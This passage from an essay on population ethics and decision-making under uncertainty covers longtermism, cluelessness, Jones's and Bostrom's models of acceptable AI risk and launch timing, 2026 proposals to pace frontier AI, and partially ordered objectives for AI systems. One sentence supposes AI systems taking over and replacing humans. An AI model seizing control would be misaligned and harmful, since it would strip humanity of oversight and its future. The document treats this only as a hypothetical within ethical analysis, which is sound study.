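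But our choices leave many lives unaffected, including those of past humans and animals and perhaps of beings on distant planets. Tarsney and Thomas call these the background population. Suppose it contains 10¹⁵ individuals with an average welfare of 1. Raising the welfare of the 10 billion people to 2 then increases the overall average by only about 0.00001. Creating a trillion people at 1.5 increases it by about 0.0005, so creating them is better on the average view.

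We can see why from the general formula. If we add n people with average welfare m to a background population of Z individuals with average welfare b, the overall average changes by

n(m − b)/(Z + n)

When Z is much larger than n, the denominator hardly depends on n. The average view therefore ranks additions by n(m − b), just as critical-level utilitarianism does when its critical level is b. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for a wide range of value functions. For instance, several egalitarian theories converge with theories that add up everyone's welfare but give extra weight to gains for the badly off.

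How large the background must be depends on which populations we are comparing. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background is orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population, and may also be orders of magnitude larger than the population of the whole region of the universe our actions could affect.

This weakens one objection to longtermism, since someone who holds the average view can no longer assume that the number of future people hardly matters. Even with convergence, though, whether adding them is good depends on the background average. Adding people at a welfare level of 1.5 makes things better if that average is 1, but worse if it is 2. Someone who accepts only the average view but does not know how well off past animals were could therefore still be unsure whether extinction would be bad.

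### Futures that might be worse than extinction

Greaves and MacAskill think that risk aversion strengthens the longtermist case, because the projects they discuss protect against catastrophe. That is right if extinction is the worst outcome, but humanity might instead survive in misery, which could be worse. Richard Pettigrew has argued that someone who cares about total welfare and is sufficiently averse to risk should therefore prefer to hasten extinction.

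Suppose that survival has a 30% chance of leading to a good future worth +3 per life, a 50% chance of a middling future worth 0, and a 20% chance of a bad future worth −3. On average, survival is worth 0.3 per life, which is better than extinction at 0. One way to model risk aversion is to start with the worst value and add each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. Survival is then worth

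−3 + 3 × 0.8² + 3 × 0.3² = −0.81

For this person, even a slight increase in the risk of extinction is an improvement. Adding a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction raises the result from −0.81 to about −0.8096. An evaluator who finds both this attitude and risk neutrality reasonable cannot rank a project that prevents extinction against doing nothing, even though she assigns a single value to each possible future.

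The same risk aversion gives her a strong reason to prevent the bad future. Shifting one percentage point of probability from the bad future to a middling one is worth 0.048 to her, while shifting one point from the middling future to a good one is worth only 0.018. A risk-neutral person would value each change at 0.03.

People might also refuse to let tiny probabilities of enormous benefits drive their choices. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail. If $1 billion lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000, and smaller donations have proportional effects, a $10,000 donation lowers the risk by only one in ten billion.

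They reply with a sequence of gambles from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, which starts with a guaranteed modest benefit and ends with a minuscule chance of an enormous one. Each gamble offers a slightly lower chance of a much better prize. Anyone with transitive preferences who rejects the last gamble must, at some step, refuse a slightly lower chance of winning, however large the prize. This sequence has the same structure as the sequence of populations and allows the same kind of answer. There are several admissible places to draw the line, and no single step fails under all of them.

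It may also be impossible to predict whether the future will be good or bad. The preprint *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) cites Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of expert political forecasts fell towards chance within five years. Longtermist estimates, by comparison, assume that lives will stay good for millions of years. In the strong form of this uncertainty, we know nothing about the far future's value. Every good future then has an equally likely bad counterpart, and the expected value of the future is zero.

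Preventing extinction would then matter only for the sake of people alive today. *Axiological Cluelessness* tests this on a $250 billion health programme that cuts the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. If we count only 50 years of life for each of today's 8 billion people, the programme is less cost-effective than the best global health charities on five of six estimates. (Those charities save a year of life for about $100.)

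A weaker form allows that we have some idea whether the future will be good. If the future contains 10¹⁶ years of life, a 50.1% chance that these years are good on balance is enough for the programme to beat the charities on four of the six estimates. In the earlier example, suppose each future life is worth +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. Its expected value is 2p − 1, so the extinction project beats the rival if p is above 55%. With 10¹⁸ future people, p only needs to be above 50.0005%.

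Such low thresholds are reassuring only if the evaluator can assign an exact probability. If the evaluator accepts any p from 45% to 65%, the expected value of a future life ranges from −0.1 to 0.3. With 10¹⁴ future people, the projects are then unranked, and a larger population would not change that. Complete ignorance doesn't obviously support exactly 50% either, since that is a very precise claim about something we know nothing about. Saving lives now is better if p is exactly 50%, whereas neither project is better if the evaluator accepts a wide enough range around 50%.

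### Improving the futures that survive

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that people who care about the long term should not focus only on preventing existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nick Bostrom has suggested, as a rule of thumb, maximising the chance of avoiding one.

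Let p be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do. A project that changes these to p′ and K′ adds

(p′ − p)K + p′(K′ − K)

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making surviving futures better. Suppose small groups can build weapons that give humanity a 1% chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but would also reduce diversity and freedom, and permanently lower the value of the future by 5%. If K is 100, the government adds 1 through survival and subtracts 5 by making the future worse, but Bostrom's rule still recommends it.

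His rule would give good advice if almost all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers several reasons for expecting this and finds none of them convincing. For instance, good societies might all improve until they reached roughly the same high level. But an immortal dictator could choose almost any kind of society, and might avoid learning what is good to keep his existing aims. People who become extremely rich might spend most of their wealth on moral goals, but those goals could still be wrong, such as building endless temples.

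Decisions made this century could also be very hard to reverse. They might include the design of a world government, the legal rights of digital beings and the ownership of resources in space. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests delaying some of these decisions, spreading power more widely, and writing renewal requirements into major treaties.

Improving futures in which humanity survives avoids the disagreement about whether adding people is good, as long as the number of people stays the same. Suppose a project creates an extra one-in-a-billion chance that each of the 10¹⁴ future people will have one more unit of welfare. It adds 100,000 units on average. The critical level cancels out, so the project beats the rival's 10,000 units whether a future life is worth −1 or +3. Greaves and MacAskill use similar reasoning about advanced AI. They expect a large future population whether or not AI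 development goes well, so people who disagree about the value of adding lives can still agree that improving those lives is good.

This assumes that the beings who replaced humans after an AI catastrophe would have welfare. If AI systems took over and none of them were conscious, the result would be much like extinction, and the disagreement about adding people would matter again.

Real proposals also involve trade-offs between goods. Whether the world government is an improvement depends on how much weight we give to diversity and freedom. It breaks even at a 1% loss of value, so an evaluator who accepts weightings that imply losses from 0.5% to 5% cannot rank it against the alternative.

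A value function with an upper limit can make improving surviving futures much less important. If the happy, free future that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe is already close to the limit, further improvements add little, while extinction loses nearly all the value. The table uses illustrative numbers to compare three projects under a function of this kind and under another that counts adding people as neither good nor bad.

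| Project | Value with an upper limit | Value if adding people is neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction | 300 | 1 |
| Improve surviving futures | 5 | 300 |
| Save lives now | 10 | 10 |

Each value function ranks a far-future project first, so strong longtermism could be true on both. But neither project outranks saving lives now on both functions. Greaves and MacAskill mention two ways to interpret their thesis for someone with several value functions. We could test the whole thesis on each function, or first work out what "near-best" means for the set of functions as a whole. The example shows that these interpretations might give different answers.

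If the evaluator can split the money and the effects are proportional to spending, putting half into each far-future project is worth about 150 on both functions, more than saving lives now. Splitting can fail if one project does harm on some weightings. In the earlier example, where a future life might be worth −1, a mix of extinction prevention and improving future lives beats the rival on every weighting only if more than 55% of the money goes to improving lives.

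### Two charities and imprecise probabilities

Even with a single value function, an evaluator may be unable to rank projects because she does not know what effects they will have. Mogensen (2019) compares two charities in *Maximal cluelessness*. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bednets and, on the estimates he cites, spends between $757 and $3,197 to achieve a benefit as great as preventing a young child's death. The Make-A-Wish Foundation arranges special experiences for seriously ill children at an average cost of about $7,500.

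Saving lives has many indirect effects, which complicate the seemingly obvious case for the bednets. It might increase the population, or decrease it if parents who expect their children to survive choose to have fewer. Studies disagree about which happens. A larger population might damage the environment or produce more inventions. All of this could slightly change the risk of extinction or the long-run course of civilisation, and Mogensen thinks such effects account for nearly all the difference in expected value between the charities.

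He argues that our evidence does not justify exact probabilities for these effects, so we should use a set of probability functions and prefer one charity to another only if it has a higher expected value on every function in the set. This rule is the intersection ordering with probabilities in place of weightings.

Suppose a donation to the bednet charity saves a child, which is worth 50 units, and the same donation to the other charity produces 1 unit. Choosing the bednets instead of the other charity might also raise or lower the risk of extinction by up to one in a trillion. If 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, each worth 1 unit, this adds or subtracts up to 100 units. The bednets could therefore be anywhere from 51 units worse to 149 units better, so the charities are unranked and Mogensen's rule permits the donor to choose either.

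Mogensen admits that he cannot prove our probabilities should be spread this widely, and relies on intuition instead. He is inclined to think that the usual rankings of charities are correct, but he knows of no convincing theory that supports them while taking both the far future and our ignorance of it seriously.

He also acknowledges a problem that Adam Elga raised for rules like this one. Suppose the probability of rain tomorrow could be anything from 30% to 70%. A first bet pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. A second pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees $5, but each has a negative expected value at some probability in that range. The rule therefore allows a person to turn down the first and then the second, missing the guaranteed $5, much as someone can end up worse off by swapping A+ for B and then B for A.

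Adding more charities to the comparison can change whether giving to Make-A-Wish is permissible. Suppose bednets look worse than granting a wish on some probability function because they lead to harmful population growth. Funding family planning would then probably do more good than granting a wish on that function. If some alternative is also better on each of the other functions, Make-A-Wish is never the best option, and a rule like Levi's forbids it. Mogensen's rule still permits it unless a single alternative is better on every function. Mogensen is not sure that suitable alternatives exist, since many projects that sound sensible have no effect or do harm.

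### Replies from longtermists

Greaves and MacAskill distinguish this kind of uncertainty from a simpler one. Almost anything we do, even going shopping, affects who will be born centuries from now, but we have no reason to expect one shop to lead to better people than another, so these effects cancel out in expectation. But work on AI safety has an intended effect, and they think it too pessimistic to say it is no more likely to succeed than to backfire.

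They also argue that reasonable probabilities don't vary enough to undermine their view. For AI safety to save only 0.001 lives per $100, the expected number of future people would have to be just 10¹⁴, the chance of an AI catastrophe would have to be 0.001%, and each $1 billion spent would have to reduce that chance by only 0.001% of its value. They don't think any reasonable set of probability functions includes one this pessimistic, though they are more confident that it would be unreasonable as someone's only estimate.

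However, this reply covers only cases where the work does a little good. The projects remain unranked if the set contains even one probability function on which safety research makes things worse, perhaps by helping developers to build dangerous systems sooner. Even if expecting harm is too pessimistic, it can be reasonable to keep such a function in the set. Greaves and MacAskill need to show that every function on which the research does harm is unreasonable, and their figures for small benefits do not show this.

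Gregory Lewis has suggested treating our estimates of long-run effects as fragile, meaning that they would probably change a lot if we thought about them longer. We can still act on a fragile estimate while looking for more information. This works well for someone who has a best guess, but Mogensen's donor doesn't have one, because she cannot say whether the bednets' long-run effects are good or bad on average.

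Lewis also pointed out that it would be surprising and suspicious if the charity that does the most good now were also the best for the far future. This is a good reason not to choose bednets automatically for their long-run effects, but it does not show which project has better long-run effects.

### Considerations nobody has thought of

The evaluator may also have left out important possibilities. Greaves and MacAskill imagine someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future. He might not have thought of the benefits of science, and might have supported spreading Christianity by force. We could be making similar mistakes.

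They think ordinary decision theory can handle this. We can add a catch-all category for everything we have not thought of, and still make the best decision given what we know. The best project might be one that nobody has imagined, but we can still choose rationally between the projects we know about.

Recent critics object that we have no basis for assigning a value to the catch-all category. Suppose the possibilities we have considered have a 90% probability and the project is worth 100,000 units in those cases. In the other 10%, its average value could be anything from −2 million to +2 million. Overall, the project is worth between −110,000 and +290,000, so it cannot be ranked against the rival, which is worth 10,000. The critics argue that good intentions do not narrow this range much, because people have often discovered considerations showing that an apparently good project was bad.

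A longtermist could answer that the unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they average out to zero. This makes sense when we choose between two shops, since we know of nothing that favours either one. It is less convincing for large projects that change research, politics and population, because their unknown effects may have a common cause. The catch-all category shows that unawareness is consistent with expected-value reasoning, but it does not supply the numbers that such reasoning needs.

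### Setting unclear effects aside

Sylvester Kollin and his co-authors have proposed a method they call bracketing for acting despite this problem. We set aside the effects whose overall value we cannot assess and choose on the basis of the rest. The donor could leave out the bednets' effects on the far future and compare the 50 units for the child with the 1 unit for the wish. She would then choose the bednets.

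Unlike the other methods, bracketing ranks the options when the full set of probability functions does not. It tends to favour saving lives now over preventing extinction if the far-future effects are the ones we cannot assess. A longtermist might object that it ignores the effects that matter most. Its supporters can reply that, however much these effects matter, they cannot guide us if we cannot tell whether they make an option better or worse.

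Bracketing also needs a rule for which effects to set aside. Suppose a policy affects three groups, and we accept two probability functions. The table gives the policy's expected effect on each group and on some combinations of them.

| People affected | On one probability function | On the other |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | +3 | −1 |
| Group 2 | −1 | +3 |
| Group 3 | −6 | 0 |
| Groups 1 and 2 | +2 | +2 |
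| Groups 1 and 3 | −3 | −1 |
| All three | −4 | +2 |

The policy's overall effect is unclear. It is good on both functions if we set group 3 aside, but bad on both if we set group 2 aside instead. Someone who brackets must either have a reason to prefer one choice or accept that the method also leaves this pair unranked. The answer may also depend on whether we divide effects by person, place or time. Bednets are an easier case, because the benefit to the child is clear and the effects on the far future seem to form a natural group.

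### Gaps in value and gaps in belief

A gap in the ranking can come from disagreement about what is good or from uncertainty about what will happen. In the extinction example, the evaluator knew the project would cut the risk by one in a billion but not how much a future life was worth. Suppose instead that each life is worth exactly 1 unit, and the project might cut the risk by up to three in a billion or raise it by one in a billion.

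| What is uncertain | Cut in risk, in billionths | Value of a future life | Project's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value only | 1 | −1 to 3 | −100,000 to 300,000 |
| Belief only | −1 to 3 | 1 | −100,000 to 300,000 |
| Both | −1 to 3 | −1 to 3 | −300,000 to 900,000 |

If the only uncertainty is about value, a project that improves future lives can avoid it, as the example of one extra unit of welfare showed. But such a project might still backfire, so it doesn't remove the uncertainty about belief.

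A range for the value of a future life can arise from both a factual question, how well off future people will be, and a moral one, which critical level to use.

Research can help with the factual part. Greaves and MacAskill suggest paying for studies of which projects work, or saving money until better opportunities appear. Suppose a study costs the equivalent of 1,000 units and would reveal whether the extinction project is worth +300,000 or −100,000. The evaluator would then choose the extinction project in the first case, for a net gain of 299,000, and the rival in the second, for a net gain of 9,000. Paying for the study is better than choosing either project immediately if the probability of the good result is between about 0.4% and 99%. She can therefore rank the study first even if she has almost no idea how likely that result is.

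Such a study may not be possible. Mogensen points out that we cannot observe effects thousands of years away, and that we seem unlikely to get good evidence about how to influence the far future. Researchers can still investigate narrower questions, such as whether saving children's lives makes the population grow, and the answers might reduce the range of reasonable probabilities. But even with a perfect forecast of how many people will live, and how well, the evaluator would still not know which critical level to use.

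## Faster or slower development of advanced AI

People are uncertain about both the values and the facts that bear on how fast to develop advanced AI. Faster development could bring cures and wealth sooner, but it leaves less time to make the systems safe. A simplified version of the choice has three options: proceed at full speed, delay by a year or two, or delay until the systems meet a safety condition.

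### What people proposed in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for a stop or a pause. According to the statement, most of which appears in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

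Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, went further in September and called for slower improvement in what AI models can do (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). He thought even an extra year or two spent getting AI systems to behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with other governments.

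Others prefer a safety condition to a fixed delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests capping the existential risk each company may create, for example at 1% a month. In a September letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws urged companies to coordinate until they make progress on safety.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China responded that Amodei's plan came from a "Cold War playbook". In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation and argued that the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, rather than being fixed. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) describes one of these principles as a speed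 limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

### Jones's model of growth and existential risk

The economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives a person who consumes c in a year the utility

u(c) = ū + c¹⁻ᵞ/(1 − γ)

The curvature γ controls how quickly extra consumption loses value. At γ = 1, the second term becomes log c. Being dead has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than being dead. Jones sets ū so that a year of life in the United States today is worth six years of consumption, based on about $250,000 for the year of life and $40,000 for a year of consumption. If today's consumption is 1, utility today is 6, and unlimited consumption would raise it only to 7 when γ is 2 and to 6.5 when γ is 3.

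Now let consumption grow at rate g, and let r be the discount rate minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Adding up everyone's discounted utility over all future years, per person alive today, gives

W = ū/r − 1/[(γ − 1)(r + (γ − 1)g)]

Using AI raises g, and perhaps lowers the death rate, but kills everyone at the outset with probability δ. It is worth using when (1 − δ) times W with AI exceeds W without it. The highest acceptable risk is therefore

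δ* = 1 − (W without AI)/(W with AI)

Take γ = 2, so ū is 7, and let r be 2%. Without AI, growth is 2% and W is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325. With AI, growth is 10% and W is 350 − 1/0.12, or about 341.7. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%.

Jones reports results for each curvature separately. The last three rows of this table come from a new calculation that uses his figures and treats the three curvatures as admissible value functions.

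| Curvature γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |
| Using AI is better on all three | below 1.9% | below 26.5% | below 2.6% | below 26.9% |
| Unranked | 1.9–35.0% | 26.5–57.2% | 2.6–93.4% | 26.9–95.1% |
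| Using AI is worse on all three | above 35.0% | above 57.2% | above 93.4% | above 95.1% |

Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. This makes far more risk acceptable because a ceiling on yearly utility limits the value of extra consumption but not the value of extra years of life.

At some levels of risk, the factual question of whether AI would halve the death rate matters more than curvature. At a risk of 20%, an evaluator who accepts all three curvatures cannot rank using AI against never using it if the death rate stays the same. If AI halves the death rate, using it is better on all three curvatures.

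The lower limits also depend on which curvatures she allows. Adding γ = 5 would cut the limit from 1.9% to about 0.6%. But if the death rate halves, the limit stays above 25% however large γ is.

Jones also has a simpler model in which people choose how long to run the AI. Consumption grows by 10% for each year of use, and each year carries the same risk of extinction. People should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. With a yearly risk of 1%, that ratio is 10. The best running time is then 40 years with γ = 1, 4.5 years with γ = 2 and 2.4 years with γ = 3, so the first 2.4 years of use are justified under all three. With a yearly risk of 2%, the ratio is 5, but a year of life is already worth 6 years of consumption at the start, so people should not use the AI at all, whichever curvature they accept.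 They should use it only if the yearly risk is below about 1.7%. An evaluator who thinks the risk could be 1% or 2% therefore can't decide whether to use the AI by settling on a curvature.

### Bostrom's model for people alive today

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches much higher figures in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would lower their death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. They would then live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. Bostrom compares the launch to dangerous surgery for someone who will otherwise die of heart disease.

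About half of the gap between Jones's 2% and Bostrom's 97% comes from their assumptions about medicine. If we put Bostrom's death rate after a successful launch into Jones's model with 10% growth, the highest acceptable risk becomes about 48% for γ = 3 and 74% for γ = 1.01. The rest of the gap comes from Jones's discounting and the longer lives he assumes people would have without AI.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's main question is how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. Suppose people die at a rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, and the risk of catastrophe falls at a continuous rate λ. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. For someone who wants to maximise expected years of life, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

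(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ)

Waiting makes things worse if the risk is already below a certain level. With Bostrom's death rates, that level is 3.4% if the risk halves every year, 18.6% if it falls by a tenth every year, and 69% if it falls by a hundredth every year. This is why, in his model, it is best to launch immediately at a 20% risk when safety research is very slow.

The next table gives the delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends under four sets of values. The third column discounts future years by 3%. The fourth also counts life after a successful launch as twice as good, and the last gives extra years less weight the more of them a person has.

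| Starting risk and yearly fall | Years of life only | With discounting | With better lives | With diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling by 1% | none | none | none | 4 days |
| 20%, falling by 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none | 1.1 years |
| 20%, falling by 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 50%, falling by 1% | none | 29 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 50%, falling by 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
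| 50%, falling by 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

When research halves the risk every year, the best delay differs by less than a year across the four sets of values. If the risk starts at 20%, every delay up to 1.9 years is better than launching immediately under all four, and every delay beyond 2.6 years is worse than one of 2.6 years. Only the delays in between are unranked against each other. The speed of research matters more here than the choice of values, since the same starting risk calls for almost no delay if research is very slow. But if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best delay ranges from zero to 29 years depending on the values.

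In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. Bostrom replied to similar criticism in the paper's online discussion that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, like a caucus in a "moral parliament". This fits the intersection ordering well, because an evaluator can include Bostrom's value function alongside others that give weight to future generations.

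### Giving future generations full weight

Jones finds that caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk from AI. With infinite consumption and no change in the death rate, less discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9% for γ = 3, and the risk falls to zero as discounting disappears. But if AI also halves the death rate, less discounting raises the acceptable risk from 27% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

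That second result depends on comparing AI now with no AI ever. If people can wait ten years and then launch a safer system, they lose only ten years of the longer lives. Jones leaves delay and spending on safety out of his model, though he notes that it may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier timing model, found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should be willing to take even bigger risks.

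Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, so the following comparison is a new calculation based on his death rates. It uses three value functions:

- Life-years: the expected remaining years of a person alive today.
- Discounted life-years: the same years discounted by 3% a year, with life after a successful launch counting double.
- Survival: the chance that humanity gets through the launch, with a 0.1% risk of extinction from other causes in each year of waiting. This represents someone who gives future generations full weight and expects their lives to be good.

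The risk starts at 20% and must fall to 1% to meet the safety condition. This takes about 4 years if the risk halves every year, 28 years if it falls by 10% a year and 298 years if it falls by 1% a year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Value function | Launch now | Wait two years | Wait until risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Life-years | 1,120 | 1,267 | 1,248 |
| 50% | Discounted life-years | 52.1 | 57.3 | 54.7 |
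| 50% | Survival | 80.0% | 94.8% | 98.6% |
| 10% | Life-years | 1,120 | 1,118 | 701 |
| 10% | Discounted life-years | 52.1 | 50.8 | 27.9 |
| 10% | Survival | 80.0% | 83.6% | 96.2% |
| 1% | Life-years | 1,120 | 1,073 | 41 |
| 1% | Discounted life-years | 52.1 | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| 1% | Survival | 80.0% | 80.2% | 73.5% |

If the risk halves every year, both kinds of delay are better than launching now on all three functions, but neither delay ranks above the other. If the risk falls by 10% a year, no option ranks above another. If it falls by 1% a year, waiting until the risk is down to 1% is the worst option on every function, even for someone who cares mainly about future generations, because humanity would face other dangers for three centuries in the meantime.

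A launch condition based on how fast the risk is falling gets more agreement than one based on a fixed level of risk. Waiting ranks higher under all three functions while another year of safety research would remove at least 4 percentage points of risk. If the risk is 20% or less and progress will not speed up later, launching ranks higher under all three once another year would remove less than 0.08 points. Between these limits, people who count only those alive today will want to launch earlier than people who give future generations full weight.

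Even the lower limit depends partly on a disputed probability, the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. If that chance were 1% instead of 0.1%, someone using the survival function would launch once another year of research reduced the risk from launching by less than about 1 percentage point. If that risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, their ideal delay would shrink from 29 years to 8.

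The agreement also depends on future lives being good. If the critical level is high enough that adding those lives makes the world worse, safer AI could count as a loss. As in the general comparison between survival and extinction, an evaluator who allows such critical levels may be unable to recommend any delay.

### A pause after the system exists

Bostrom thinks safety research would speed up once developers had a system capable of superintelligence but had not yet released it, because they could study the real system and use its abilities to help. In one of his scenarios, research lowers the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

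The three value functions also partly agree in this scenario. All three favour waiting for about the first 11 months if the risk is 20% when the system becomes available, and for about the first three and a half months if it is 5%. Someone using the survival function would wait much longer in both cases.

Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The survival function supports going slowly in the final stage, but not necessarily going fast before it. When Bostrom treats the timing of both stages as a choice, he often finds that early development should speed up, because people are dying in the meantime. Someone who gives future generations full weight has less reason to hurry, since even a decade is a small part of the time those generations might have.

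### How productive safety research is

Nobody has measured how quickly safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, studies a regulator who must promise limits on both monthly risk and delay without knowing this rate. In his main scenario, the final system without protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as allowed, so research must halve the danger 5.8 times. At the research productivity he derives from the AI Futures Project's judgments, each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety, for a total of about 17 months.

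Development at full speed would take 18 months, and the regulator allows at most 12 months of delay because a rival might catch up during a longer delay, so development can take up to 30 months. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as estimated, no policy can satisfy both promises.

One of Gan's policies does safety research first, then repeats the original development path with the extra computing power that has become available in the meantime. At the lowest productivity for which this policy keeps both promises, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. On all three value functions, accepting a year's delay for this reduction is much better than going at full speed. But both probabilities are based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements.

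The same comparison applies to Amodei's case for an extra year or two. If the risk starts at 20%, a two-year delay scores higher on all three functions than launching now when it lowers the risk by at least 6.1 percentage points, and lower on all three when it lowers the risk by less than 0.16 points. People who accept his claim that the time could "greatly reduce" the risk can therefore support the delay without settling how much future generations count, and people who think the research would achieve almost nothing can reject it without settling that either.

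### Safety measures that cost no time

A measure that makes AI safer without delaying it or costing anything else would dominate doing nothing. Bostrom's work on safety testing gives some idea of how rare such measures are. He compares the best launch policy with and without tests in eight scenarios. On average, testing leads to these changes:

| Effect of testing | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Later launch, lower risk | 4 |
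| Earlier launch, higher risk | 2 |
| Earlier launch, same risk | 2 |

Testing improves the result in all eight scenarios under Bostrom's value function, but it is at least as good on both launch date and risk in only the last two. In the other six, ranking the options requires weighing time against safety.

Gan studies six rules for slowing or redirecting AI development, and only one of them, a "safety floor", leaves capability research at full speed. It moves computing power from customers to safety research, so customers are worse off. The rule therefore isn't better on every good, but nearly all weightings might still favor it. Suppose it cost everyone 1% of a year's consumption. On Jones's figures, the life of a person with 40 years left is worth 240 years of consumption, so the rule would be worth its cost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.004 percentage points.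 This threshold is the same for every utility curvature Jones considers, because he always values a year of life at six years of consumption. Giving weight to good future lives would lower the threshold.

Evaluators inside AI companies would cause little delay if they only observed and reported. If they could block a launch, companies would again have to choose between speed and safety. Governments could build the tools that the July signatories wanted without using them, so building them might also seem to require no such choice. But Bostrom lists many ways that even a campaign for a pause might backfire. It could intensify competition between countries, or discredit later warnings if the predicted disaster did not happen. Enforcing a pause might push development into secret military projects or require a powerful system of control that outlasts the pause.

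A small lasting harm of this kind can reverse the result. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, and enforcing a two-year delay permanently makes the future 5% less valuable, as the world government did in the example from *Beyond Existential Risk*. The delay's score on the survival function drops from 83.6% to 79.4%, just below the 80% for launching now. The two functions that count only people alive today already ranked launching now higher, so the delay is worse on all three. If safety research halved the risk every year instead, the delay would score about 90% on the survival function and would still be better on all three, provided the harm to people alive today was small.

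## An AI system that ranks outcomes only partially

Designers usually have an AI system rank outcomes by giving it a single objective function that scores all of them. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues against this when the system's decisions affect who lives and how well, as with an autonomous weapon or software that allocates doctors' time. A single score always gives a complete ranking, and population ethicists have proved that no complete ranking of populations can meet certain short lists of conditions, each of which most people find hard to give up.

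One theorem he uses, from Arrhenius, has four conditions. Two are versions of Dominance Addition and Inequality Aversion, the principles behind the argument from Pareto. The third is that an equal population gets better if everyone in it becomes better off. The fourth is that some very happy population is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living. Dominance Addition and Inequality Aversion imply that some larger, equal population with very low welfare is at least as good as that happy population. Slightly raising everyone's welfare in the larger population then makes it better than the happy one, which contradicts the fourth condition.

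Eckersley considers several ways to keep a single function. A system could learn it from human choices, but those choices reflect the same conflicting principles, and a complete ranking must break one of the conditions however the system acquired it. A designer could fix an exchange rate between, say, total and average welfare, but the rate would work only for populations near the size it was designed for. With 8 billion people at welfare 5, multiplying the average by 8 billion gives it the same weight as the total. With the same multiplier and 8 trillion people at that level, the average contributes only 0.1% as much as the total. The designer could also accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as some philosophers do, but Eckersley thinks that would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about which to accept.

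### Eckersley's two alternatives

Eckersley's first proposal is a partially ordered objective, which can leave two outcomes unranked. The system's rankings never contradict any of Arrhenius's conditions, but it leaves some pairs unranked that a condition requires it to rank. Eckersley proves that at least two conditions must fail in this way, for the same reason that one gap could not block the sequence of populations. The designer still has to decide which ones, so a partial ordering does not entirely avoid the dispute over the conditions.

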